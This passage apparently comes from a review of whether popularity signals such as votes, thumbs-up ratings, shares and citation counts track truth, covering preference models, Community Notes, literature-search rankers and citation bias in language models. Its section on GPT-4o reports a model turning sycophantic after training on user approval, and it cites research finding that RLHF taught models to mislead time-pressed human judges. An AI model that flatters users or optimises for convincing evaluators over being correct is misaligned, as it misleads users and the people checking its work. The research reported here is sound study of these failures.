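Askell and colleagues gave answers with a negative vote total a score of −1. For each question, they picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher one "better". An answer with 7 upvotes scored 3. An answer with 3 upvotes scored 2, or 3 if the asker had accepted it, in which case the two answers could not form a pair. Acceptance may be better evidence of correctness than an ordinary upvote, because askers can often try the solution themselves. The researchers also added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of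 Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

Training on these pairs first helped the preference model learn from much smaller sets of human judgments. The tests covered summaries, everyday common sense and ethics, so they do not show whether the votes taught it to recognise true statements. Plain labels of "good" or "bad" were more useful than the exact ranking of the answers, with about 5% better performance on average when the second stage of training used 500 pairs. The researchers suspect that the model had to unlearn parts of the forum ranking when it moved to a new task.

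A comment's score also depends on when it was posted, since early comments have more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues made from Reddit, accounts for this by counting comment A as preferred to comment B only if A has the higher score even though it was posted later. The dataset contains 385,000 such pairs from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to law. The description of *DataComp-LM* mentions no such correction in its choice of top ELI5 answers, some of which may have scored highest partly because they were posted early.

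The dataset's creators warn that the preferred answer "is not necessarily the more factual one". Most comments give no sources, although a few forums expect them, such as one where historians answer questions. The creators also point out that Reddit users can see earlier votes, so the scores may differ from what people would have chosen independently.

### The thumbs-up and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

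OpenAI says users sometimes rate more agreeable answers higher. In its early assessment, the new thumbs-up signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI did not publish a test of the thumbs-up signal alone, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

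User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on those results. If users rate flattery highly, a comparison based on their ratings will tend to favor a model that has learned to flatter. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

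OpenAI still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky. These positions are compatible, because a user who runs code that fails has good evidence against the answer, while a user who enjoys reading an answer may have no evidence about whether it is right.

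In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems within a few minutes. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming problems. Judges with more time, or with a way to check the answers, would probably have made fewer of these mistakes.

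### How much of a score is luck

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured how far early votes influence later ones on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups: 4,049 received one artificial upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received one artificial downvote, and the rest received no artificial vote. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been about equally good on average.

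The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment in the untreated group. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them with upvotes. The artificial upvotes produced herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no significant herding in discussions of economics or information technology.

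This resembles the information cascades described earlier, but it is less extreme because many users kept voting by their own judgment. It also shows a limit of the timing rule in the Stanford dataset, since a later comment with a higher score may have overcome its rival's head start because of one lucky early vote.

Popularity depended even more on chance in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

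The charts in the eight worlds differed considerably even though all began with the same songs and no downloads, which suggests that quality alone did not determine success. Visible counts also made the most popular songs more dominant. The effect was stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

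The best songs in the experiment still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. A vote count may likewise separate very good answers from very bad ones but be a poor guide to the many in between. However, the experiment defined quality as what people liked when they chose alone, and on a factual question even independent votes could favour a wrong answer.

### Shares of true and false news

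On social media, false claims can get more shares than true ones. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is one original tweet and all its retweets, so a single rumour can have many cascades. Six fact-checking organisations had examined the rumours, and their verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time.

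False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after accounting for the age, activity and followers of the accounts that posted them. Retweet cascades of true claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of cascades of false claims reached between 1,000 and 100,000. In this sample, a very high share count was therefore evidence against a claim. Automated accounts did not explain the difference, since they spread true and false claims at about the same rate. The false claims were more novel, which may be why people shared them. Surprise may also help explain why unsound research attracts citations.

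The sample is unusual because fact-checkers mostly examine doubtful claims. It contains about 82,600 false cascades and only 24,400 true ones. Ordinary true news, such as an election result or a football score, can spread very widely without any fact-checker checking it. Vosoughi and colleagues got similar results for about 13,000 cascades that fact-checkers had not examined, but these were also rumours, so the finding should not be extended to shared news in general.

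Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021). The original study had reported that false news also spread in a different pattern, through longer chains of retweets. Juul and Ugander pointed out that large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they contain. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in pattern almost disappeared.

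The difference in size still holds. Their result suggests that false news spreads in much the same way as true news but is somewhat more infectious, meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on. The shape of a claim's cascade would therefore give a program trying to detect false claims very little information beyond the number of shares.

### Votes from people who usually disagree

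Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), gives less weight to one-sided support when counting votes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

The basic model, which the company has published, predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

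predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, and i_u is higher for users who tend to rate all notes as helpful. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The model estimates them from the ratings alone, with no data on users' politics, and users who rate notes similarly get similar values of f_u. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, the user is more likely to approve of the note. The term i_n is the part of the note's helpfulness that shared viewpoints do not explain. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if it has enough ratings and i_n is at least 0.40.

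For example, suppose that 60% of the raters on each of two opposing sides find note A helpful, while 90% of one side and 10% of the other find note B helpful. If 80 of every 100 raters belong to the side that likes note B, a simple count gives 60% for A and 74% for B, so B ranks higher. Now suppose that the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that μ and i_u are zero for simplicity. Note A then has i_n = 0.6. Note B has i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so A ranks higher. The real model also penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f_n, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

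Agreement between opponents is better evidence than the same number of votes from allies, because opponents are less likely to make the same mistakes for the same reasons. They can still share a misconception. The raters also judge a note's helpfulness, which is not quite the same as its truth.

The notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 public notes on that topic and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. They did not examine the notes that failed to gain enough support. Most of the notes that volunteers proposed might have been accurate, so the study cannot show how well the voting rule separated accurate notes from inaccurate ones.

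The main weakness of Community Notes is that they appear late. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared.

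Many notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X had not shown those notes to all users for 209 of the posts (74%). Opposing sides are least likely to agree on divisive subjects such as elections, so the system can withhold an accurate note because one side dislikes it.

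## Citation counts in literature search and research assistants

Scientific papers have no upvotes, so tools that search the literature often use citations instead. A research assistant typically answers a question in five steps:

1. Query. A language model turns the question into search terms. As Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, their assistant also picks out any year, journal or field that the user asked for. Journal standing matters at this step only if the user names a journal.
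2. First retrieval. A search engine picks candidates from millions of papers. It may boost highly cited papers or sort by citation count.
3. Reranking. A slower model compares each candidate with the question. Developers can add a citation term to its score.
4. Evidence extraction. A language model quotes or summarises the useful passages, sometimes with the paper's citation count and journal in view.
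5. Written answer. The model writes from this evidence. It may favour some papers because of those details, or follow their references to others.

Developers of literature search tools and research assistants use citations in different ways. Some treat a high count as a sign of quality, so a highly cited paper can rank above papers that match the query better. Others use the count only to break ties between papers that match equally well. A system can also follow citation links from one relevant paper to others on the same subject, which doesn't require assuming that well-cited papers are better.

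### Semantic Scholar's ranker

Several research assistants get candidate papers from Semantic Scholar, a free search engine run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) describes how its ranker worked at the time. A text search that boosted highly cited papers fetched 1,000 candidates from about 190 million papers. A model then reordered the candidates using 22 features. Most of these measured how well the query matched the title, abstract, authors or journal, but three used citations: the total, the number of "key" citations, and the total divided by the paper's age. Ai2's public code, *s2search*, requires a citation count for every paper.

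Key citations appear to be the ones that *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) calls "highly influential". The citing and cited papers must have no author in common, and the citing text must suggest that the citing paper used the cited work, for example through the words "build upon" or a reference to a table or figure. Such a citation is better evidence of influence than a passing mention, but it doesn't show that the cited claim is true.

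The model learned from users' clicks after Feldman discarded about a third of the search records as nonsensical. He kept a record if the clicked papers all had more citations than the unclicked ones, were all newer, or matched the query better in the title, author or journal field. This removed some records in which users chose less-cited papers, so clicks in the remaining records went to more-cited papers more often than in the full set.

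To choose between versions of the model, two people broke 250 real queries into parts such as author, year and topic. A version passed a query if its top results matched every part and were sorted by either citations or recency. The pass rate rose from about 0.7 to 0.93 during development. In a live trial, users clicked about 8% more often with the new ranker. They probably found its results more relevant, but the trial did not isolate the effect of the citation features, and clicks do not show whether a paper's findings are correct.

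### Where assistants add citation counts

OpenScholar, an open research assistant described by Asai, He and colleagues (2024), uses citation counts twice. It gathers passages by text similarity from 45 million papers, by web search and by keyword search. For each keyword, it takes the ten most-cited papers from Semantic Scholar. A reranker trained to judge relevance then scores all the passages, and the system adds a normalised citation count to each score. The other two searches can still find a little-cited paper, but its low citation count puts it at a disadvantage in the final ranking.

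ScholarQA, now part of Asta, does not use citation counts in its own ranking formula. Its passage search weights similarity of meaning at 60% and keyword matches at 40%. A reranker then compares each passage with the question and keeps the best 50. ScholarQA also takes up to 20 abstracts from Semantic Scholar's keyword search, so citation counts may still have an indirect effect. When writing the answer, it can use the abstracts of papers cited in the quotes it extracted, which lets it cite foundational work that the search missed.

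PaperQA2, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, uses a language model to summarise each candidate passage and score its relevance. The model's prompt includes the paper's citation count and an estimate of the journal's quality, according to *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark* (Rodriques and Skarlinski, 2025). The documentation for Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* gives this example: "This article has 243 citations and is from a domain leading peer-reviewed journal." No formula sets the weight of this information, so its effect depends on the model, which may itself favour famous papers.

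### How a citation term changes the order

Suppose a search engine scores each paper as

score = relevance + w · log₁₀(1 + citations),

where w sets the weight of citations. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 citations to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Suppose a hypothetical search in 2026 returns three papers, each with a relevance score, where a higher score means a closer match. Paper A, from 2014, has 3,000 citations and a relevance of 0.70. Paper B, from 2025, has 40 citations and a relevance of 0.85. Paper C, from 2020, is in a small field of mathematics and has 60 citations and a relevance of 0.80.

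| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only (w = 0) | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.800 | B, C, A |
| w = 0.05 | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.889 | B, C, A |
| w = 0.07 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.925 | B, A, C |
| w = 0.10 | 1.048 | 1.011 | 0.979 | A, B, C |
| w = 0.30 | 1.743 | 1.334 | 1.336 | A, C, B |
| w = 0.10, citations per year | 0.940 | 1.011 | 0.904 | B, A, C |
| w = 0.10, citations relative to age and field | 0.849 | 0.945 | 0.932 | B, C, A |

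Paper A overtakes C when w passes about 0.06, and B when w passes about 0.08. At 0.30, the order is the same as sorting by citations alone. Counting citations per year removes most of A's eleven-year head start and puts B back on top. The last row divides each paper's count by the average for papers of the same age and field, here assumed to be 100 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. A still has the highest ratio, at 30 times the average, but its lead is now too small to make up for its weaker match.

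Normalising makes the comparison fairer to new papers and small fields, but it doesn't show that citations track reliability. The replication evidence suggests at most a small w for judging reliability. In the simpler of Dougherty and Horne's two models, if B had a 50% chance of replicating, A would have about a 58% chance (range 34% to 77%). These figures come from psychology and may not apply elsewhere.

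A strict tie-breaker would use citations only when two papers' relevance scores were almost equal, say within 0.01, so it would leave B, C and A in that order. Small boosts have a similar effect. The research tool Keenious ranks journal and conference papers slightly above works with no identifiable venue. It also boosts papers in the language of the query, because English-language work dominates citation counts and would otherwise fill the results.

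### Following links instead of counting them

If a paper helps to answer a question, the papers it cites and the later papers that cite it are often about the same subject. PaperQA2 has a tool that searches these neighbours, which Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe in *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks*:

1. It starts from papers with a passage that the model scored at least 8 out of 10 for relevance.
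2. It collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them.
3. It keeps those linked to enough of the starting papers, by default a third of them. With six starting papers, a candidate needs two links.
4. The system retrieves these papers and can judge their passages like any others.

The overlap rule in the third step somewhat favours popular papers, since a standard method that everyone in the field cites will pass easily. But a paper published last month can also pass before anyone has cited it, because it only has to cite two of the starting papers.

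*SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also follows citation links in both directions when its first results seem insufficient. A language model labels each abstract's role, such as theory or experiment, looks for chains in which one paper supports another, and ranks papers by the strength of these chains. The system uses no centrality score. *Idea2Prior* (2026), another paper-search system, instructs its model that a citation link alone does not make a paper relevant.

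### Do citation signals improve the results?

One direct test found that adding citation counts made retrieval worse. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) combined a text-based ranking with one based on log(1 + citations), at many different weights, to predict which papers review articles would cite. The combined rankings generally found fewer of the cited papers than the text ranking alone, and combining the text ranking with recency did no better. Among papers with similar content, the reviews were apparently not much more likely to cite famous ones.

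Another benchmark, *MUSES* (2026), tests whether a system can find the literature behind a researcher's next paper. For the top ten results on its main set of cases, ranking by popularity scored 0.33 and a standard keyword search scored 5.04. The best text-embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, scored 6.95. Personalised PageRank, in which the random surfer keeps returning to a chosen set of starting papers, scored 8.77. Links were therefore much more useful as paths from relevant papers than as a measure of overall popularity. On another set of cases, however, a text-embedding model beat personalised PageRank by 5.37 to 4.46.

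Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 with and without its link-following tool on 200 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from a single recent paper. The tool increased the share of all questions that PaperQA2 answered correctly. It had no major effect on precision, the share answered correctly when unanswered questions are excluded. The gain seems to come from finding the right paper more often.

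It is less clear whether showing a model the citation count helps. When Skarlinski and colleagues removed the whole step in which the model scores and summarises passages, accuracy and precision fell. But that step also lets the model read each passage closely, so the test is weak evidence about the value of the citation count in the prompt.

When Ding and colleagues replaced SciRAG's ranking by citation chains with ranking by text similarity, its score for checking biomedical claims fell by 10.7 points. The change also removed the role labels and the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the citation links. On yes-or-no medical questions, SciRAG's score rose from 76.2 with no extra retrieval to 84.1 with two levels of it, then fell with more levels. Ding and colleagues suspect that loosely related papers distracted the model.

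### Tests that reward what humans cited

Many benchmarks count a paper as a right answer if a human author cited it. For *LitSearch* (2024), GPT-4 wrote questions from passages that contain citations, and a system has to find the cited papers. A system gets credit for finding famous papers that authors cite out of habit or courtesy, but not for finding a better paper that the author missed.

In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) examined the relevance of 9,204 references chosen by humans for 250 computer science preprints from June 2025, leaving out unusable references. A language model read the full text of each preprint and the title and abstract of each reference, then rated the reference's relevance from 0 to 5. Only 51.4% of the human-chosen references scored 3 or more, which the researchers call at least moderately relevant. For lists of the same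 length from the two best AI rerankers, the shares were 86.0% and 87.8%.

Many of the low-scoring references were to famous works that researchers use as tools, such as Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and PyTorch, a popular software library. Authors have good reason to credit such tools, but ImageNet, a general image benchmark cited in one paper on surgical video, would be of little use to someone looking for research on that subject. Human authors also cited their own earlier work more. About 5.1% of their references shared an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2% of the references chosen by the best rerankers.

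*Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016) found that references with more citations tended to rank lower for relevance.

The gap between 51% and 88% probably overstates how much better the AI lists are. The rerankers and the judge worked from the same texts and had nearly the same task, so they were likely to agree. Sahu and colleagues used a single judge and have not yet checked its ratings against people's. The gap also shrinks if the cut-off is lowered to a score of 2, which means that a paper treats the subject as a secondary element. About 90% of the human references then pass, compared with at least 98% for the two rerankers.

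Sahu and colleagues did not compare relevance with citation counts, so their study doesn't show how much these benchmarks reward popularity. Popularity did poorly in *MUSES*, which suggests that a few famous papers provide some easy points but not many. Semantic Scholar's 250-query test rewarded popularity more directly, because putting the top results in citation order was one of the two ways to satisfy its ordering rule.

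Benchmarks based on reference lists may also overstate the performance of systems that follow references. In Sahu and colleagues' tests, ordinary keyword search found less than 20% of the cited papers however many results it returned. Systems that followed bibliographies up to three steps found more than 80% within their first 10,000 results. Some of that gain is useful coverage, but part may arise because authors also find their references by following bibliographies.

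### Which papers Asta cites

Ai2 has published data on what its assistant, Asta, cites. Over more than seven months, Asta answered 113,292 queries from users who had agreed to share data, and made about 4.95 million citations to 2.07 million papers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 was cited most, with 919 citations. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, was second with 620.

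These totals are small compared with 4.95 million, which fits the earlier finding that Asta spreads its citations more evenly than human authors do. Nearly all of the difference comes from the top 0.5% of papers, which received 7.1% of Asta's citations and 18.3% of human authors' citations. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that human authors may cite a few foundational papers whatever their topic, while Asta cites a paper only if it is relevant to the question. The low relevance scores for Adam and PyTorch support this explanation.

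However, the analysis does not directly test whether Asta favors papers that are already highly cited. Atmakuri and colleagues ranked papers by the citations they received from each source during the study period, not by how highly cited they were beforehand. If Asta had cited 1,000 highly cited papers ten times each and nothing else, its citations would have been evenly distributed, but all of them would have gone to papers that were already highly cited. A better test would take papers equally relevant to a question and check whether Asta chooses the ones that already have more citations.

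The comparison also included only papers that Asta and human authors had each cited at least once and whose full text Asta can search. Without the full-text restriction, the top 1% received 11.7% of Asta's citations and 18.7% of human authors' citations, a smaller gap in the same direction.

### A cheap filter against junk

The best argument for using citation counts is that they may help remove the worst papers with very little computation. A large index inevitably includes some junk, such as papers from predatory journals, which charge authors but provide little or no real peer review. OpenAlex, the open catalogue of research, notes that no authoritative list of these journals exists and leaves the filtering to its users. The index already includes a citation count for most papers, and a program can check it far faster than a language model can read the paper.

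Suppose 100 of 1,000 older papers are junk, and 70% of the junk papers and 20% of the legitimate ones have never been cited. Dropping every uncited paper removes 70 junk papers and 180 legitimate ones, which cuts the share of junk from 10% to 4%. That might be worthwhile for a quick overview, but not for a systematic review that needs every relevant study. Ranking uncited papers lower instead would keep the legitimate ones available.

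A filter of this kind needs only a low threshold. Citations beyond the first few need not raise a paper's score, so Papers A, B and C would all pass and the engine would rank them by relevance. The threshold should also depend on a paper's age and field, since almost no paper is cited in its first weeks. OpenAlex warns that traditional indexes sometimes exclude excellent work because it isn't in English or comes from the Global South, and a citation threshold could have the same effect.

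A filter based on the journal can assess new papers that have few citations, because the journal already has a record. The code of Local Deep Research, an open-source research assistant, includes a table of about 217,000 sources with a field that marks predatory ones. Such a list still depends on someone's judgment of each journal. Neither citation counts nor journal filters would reliably catch retracted papers, which received about 0.11% of Asta's citations, because many of them appeared in respected journals and are well cited.

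## How language models favour well-known papers and sources

A literature search tool favours famous papers if a developer puts citation counts into its ranking formula. A language model can favour them without such a formula, because it learns best what its training text repeats most often. A paper with thousands of citations appears in thousands of reference lists, as well as in lecture notes, blog posts and forum threads, while an obscure paper may appear only a few times.

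### Better recall of popular facts

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. Each page that states a fact makes the model slightly more likely to reproduce it. Developers remove duplicate pages, but the model still learns repeatedly from different pages that state the same fact in different words.

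Models are more accurate about well-known subjects. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models of that time did far better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. Looking up documents helped most with obscure subjects, so Mallen and colleagues used popularity to decide whether a model should search or rely on memory. Popularity is a sensible signal for this decision because it helps predict what a model is likely to answer correctly from memory.

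In a test by Junichiro Niimi, GPT-4.1 tended to give more accurate references for highly cited papers. For *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked the model to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without a search tool, and checked the 100 references by hand. According to the longer version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi scored 81 of the references to real papers by how closely they matched the true record. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. GPT-4.1 gave correct titles and first authors at fairly low citation counts, but correct journal names and page numbers required many more citations.

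Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces a reference almost word for word once the paper has more than about 1,000 citations. That threshold looks doubtful. If the fitted line uses natural logarithms, as Niimi's other figures do, it gives a paper with 1,000 citations an average match of only about 0.74, which is lower than the 0.80 scored by a reference with invented co-authors and a wrong journal. A straight line may fit badly if recall levels off for highly cited papers, but the evidence that recall improves with citations is stronger than the evidence for the threshold.

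A model's accurate recall of a reference also doesn't show that the paper is right. The model would probably reproduce the reference for a retracted paper with 2,000 citations as accurately as for an equally cited sound one.

### Popular errors

Repetition helps a model learn errors in the same way. Suppose that 70% of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. A model that matched its training text perfectly would give the myth a probability of 70%, and would be wrong every time if it always chose the most likely answer. Real models do better than this when the context helps, since a question phrased like an exam paper calls for a different continuation from one phrased like a joke. But training a model to predict the next token does not in itself favour true answers over common ones.

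Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called such errors imitative falsehoods and published TruthfulQA in 2021 to test for them. It has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. One would expect this if larger models learn popular text, including its myths, more thoroughly.

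Later training corrects much of this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than its predecessor on these questions after pretraining, but much better after training on human feedback. Today's much stronger models probably answer most of them correctly. However, the questions and answers have been public for five years, so a high score could partly reflect models having learned corrections of these particular myths. It would be weaker evidence that models avoid popular errors nobody has listed, such as a well-cited finding in a small field that later failed to replicate.

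### References written from memory

Language models suggesting references from memory tend to favour papers that already have many citations. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues took 166 machine-learning papers, hid the references in their introductions and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing ones. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference appeared in every publication period and remained after controls for title length, number of authors and venue.

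Part of such a gap could reflect models' more accurate recall of famous papers rather than a preference for them. A suggestion enters the comparison only if it matches a real paper, so if GPT-4 garbled the title of an obscure one, the researchers would have counted that suggestion as non-existent.

In the follow-up study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest nearly 275,000 references for 10,000 papers from all fields. About 43% matched a real paper. Around 90% of the matches were among the top 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate for the references chosen by humans. The researchers also compared GPT-4o's real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the most cited works in that paper's own reference list,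 and GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. The suggestions were about as close to the paper's subject as the references chosen by humans, so the model was not simply naming famous papers at random.

A larger audit also suggests that models favour highly cited papers, but its comparison has two weaknesses. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and confirmed that 40,529 of them exist. The confirmed references had a median citation count of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields studied. However, Naser gives no source for the field medians. The prompts also asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and a person given the same request would have named highly cited papers too.

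Every model in this audit received the same prompts. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano invented the smallest shares of their references (11% and 23%) and had the highest median citation counts, both above 1,000. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented about half of theirs and had the lowest medians, around 360. The two GPT-5 models also gave far fewer references. A model can invent less by citing only the papers that appeared most often in its training data, so a developer who trains against fabrication may unintentionally strengthen the bias towards well-known papers.

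Naser also proposes filtering titles by how many models suggest them, which would favour well-known papers. A title that only one model suggested matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a title that three or more models suggested. Agreement works well here because invented titles vary from model to model, whereas several models can reproduce the title of the same real paper. But the papers whose titles several models reproduce are likely to be the famous ones, so the filter would probably discard many real but obscure papers along with the invented ones.

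*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes hard to reconcile with the other studies, and it provides little evidence for or against a preference for highly cited papers. The researchers report in the abstract that models tend to recommend more highly cited papers, but in the results section they report that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on a list of 50 important papers in the field. They had compiled that list partly by sorting papers by citations, which made it an unusually high standard for comparison. They also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed little-known papers from the comparison.

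### Fewer critical citations

Models also cite papers for different purposes than people do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, tested this on 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences in 2025. For each sentence with a citation, the researchers removed it and gave a model the sentences before and after, along with the paper's title and section heading. The model had to write a replacement and choose real papers to cite. Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

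All six models tested generally chose more heavily cited papers than people did for the same type of citation, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose less cited papers than people did (0.88 and 0.78 times as many citations).

About 19% of the human citations were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models. When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time, and in 12% to 31% of cases it supported the cited work instead. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the models were given only the neighbouring sentences, which don't always show that the author was about to disagree. But a model that produced contrasting citations at the human rate would have offset the loss by adding criticism elsewhere, and none did. Giving GPT-5.1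 live web search left the tone essentially unchanged.

Liu and colleagues relied on a model to label the sentences, but its labels agreed moderately well with those of human annotators. A second model labelled even fewer sentences in the machine-written text as contrasting. All the papers came from one field, so the rates may differ in others.

Only a small share of the citations to a failed study mention the failure. If models write more of the literature in the way these six did, later readers and programs will find even fewer warnings in the text around a citation. The same study also found that human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator for 7% to 10% of the references that the researchers could trace, while the share was less than 2% for every model. This is an advantage of the models, because personal ties have nothing to do with whether a paper is sound.

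### A possible feedback loop

These habits could reinforce themselves, and so speed up the cumulative advantage that famous papers already enjoy:

1. An author asks a model for references, and the model suggests highly cited papers.
2. The author uses some of them, and their citation counts rise.
3. The new paper enters the training text of later models, which now contains more mentions of the same works. Search tools that use citation counts rank those works higher as well.
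4. Later models suggest them even more readily.

There is good evidence for the first step. For the second, Niimi cites an audit of three leading language-technology conferences that found nearly 300 accepted papers with at least one non-existent reference. Many of those references presumably came from models, which suggests that some authors use a model's suggestions without checking that the papers exist. The audit didn't measure how many real but overexposed papers get into reference lists in the same way. Algaba and colleagues warn that models may reshape citation practices over time, but their study, like those by Naser and by Liu and colleagues, measured only what the model suggested. None of these studies followed the suggestions into published papers and then into a later model.

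A rough calculation shows how much the size of the loop depends on the second step. Suppose that people give 30% of their citations to the top 1% of papers, and that a model always gives them twice the share found in its training text. If authors take one reference in ten from the model, the share rises to 33% in the first round (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60%). Later rounds add less and less, and it settles at about 34%. If authors take one reference in four, the share rises to 37.5% in the first round and eventually settles at 45%. In general, if a is the fraction of references that come from the model, the share settles at

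30% × (1 − a) / (1 − 2a),

as long as a is small enough that the model's own share stays below 100%. The calculation assumes that each new model learns only from the latest papers and that people's own choices never change. Older training text would slow the loop, and people who copy the new reference lists would strengthen it.

Asta, a search-based tool, spreads its citations more evenly than human authors do, so authors who get their references from tools like it might weaken the loop in which models suggest highly cited papers and those papers gain more citations. A direct test would give a random half of a group of authors access to a model's suggestions, then compare the citation counts of the works each half cites.

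### The same claim under different names

A model also has to choose among sources it is given. Researchers can test for source preference in this setting by keeping the content the same and changing only the name attached to it. "Preference" here means a measurable shift in the model's choices, without implying anything about what the model wants.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts from invented sources, so that the models could not have learned about either in training. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which answer was right. Their measure is

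source preference = P(answer A, sources shown) − P(answer A, sources hidden),

where P is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when it sees no sources. If that rises to 75% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media account, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any leaning towards A that has nothing to do with the source. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first or second.

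Every model favoured a claim with a named source over one without. When both claims had sources, the models overall favoured government most, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government and newspapers over both types of individual. Between two newspapers, all the models tended to favour the one with the higher circulation, and between two social media accounts, the one with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

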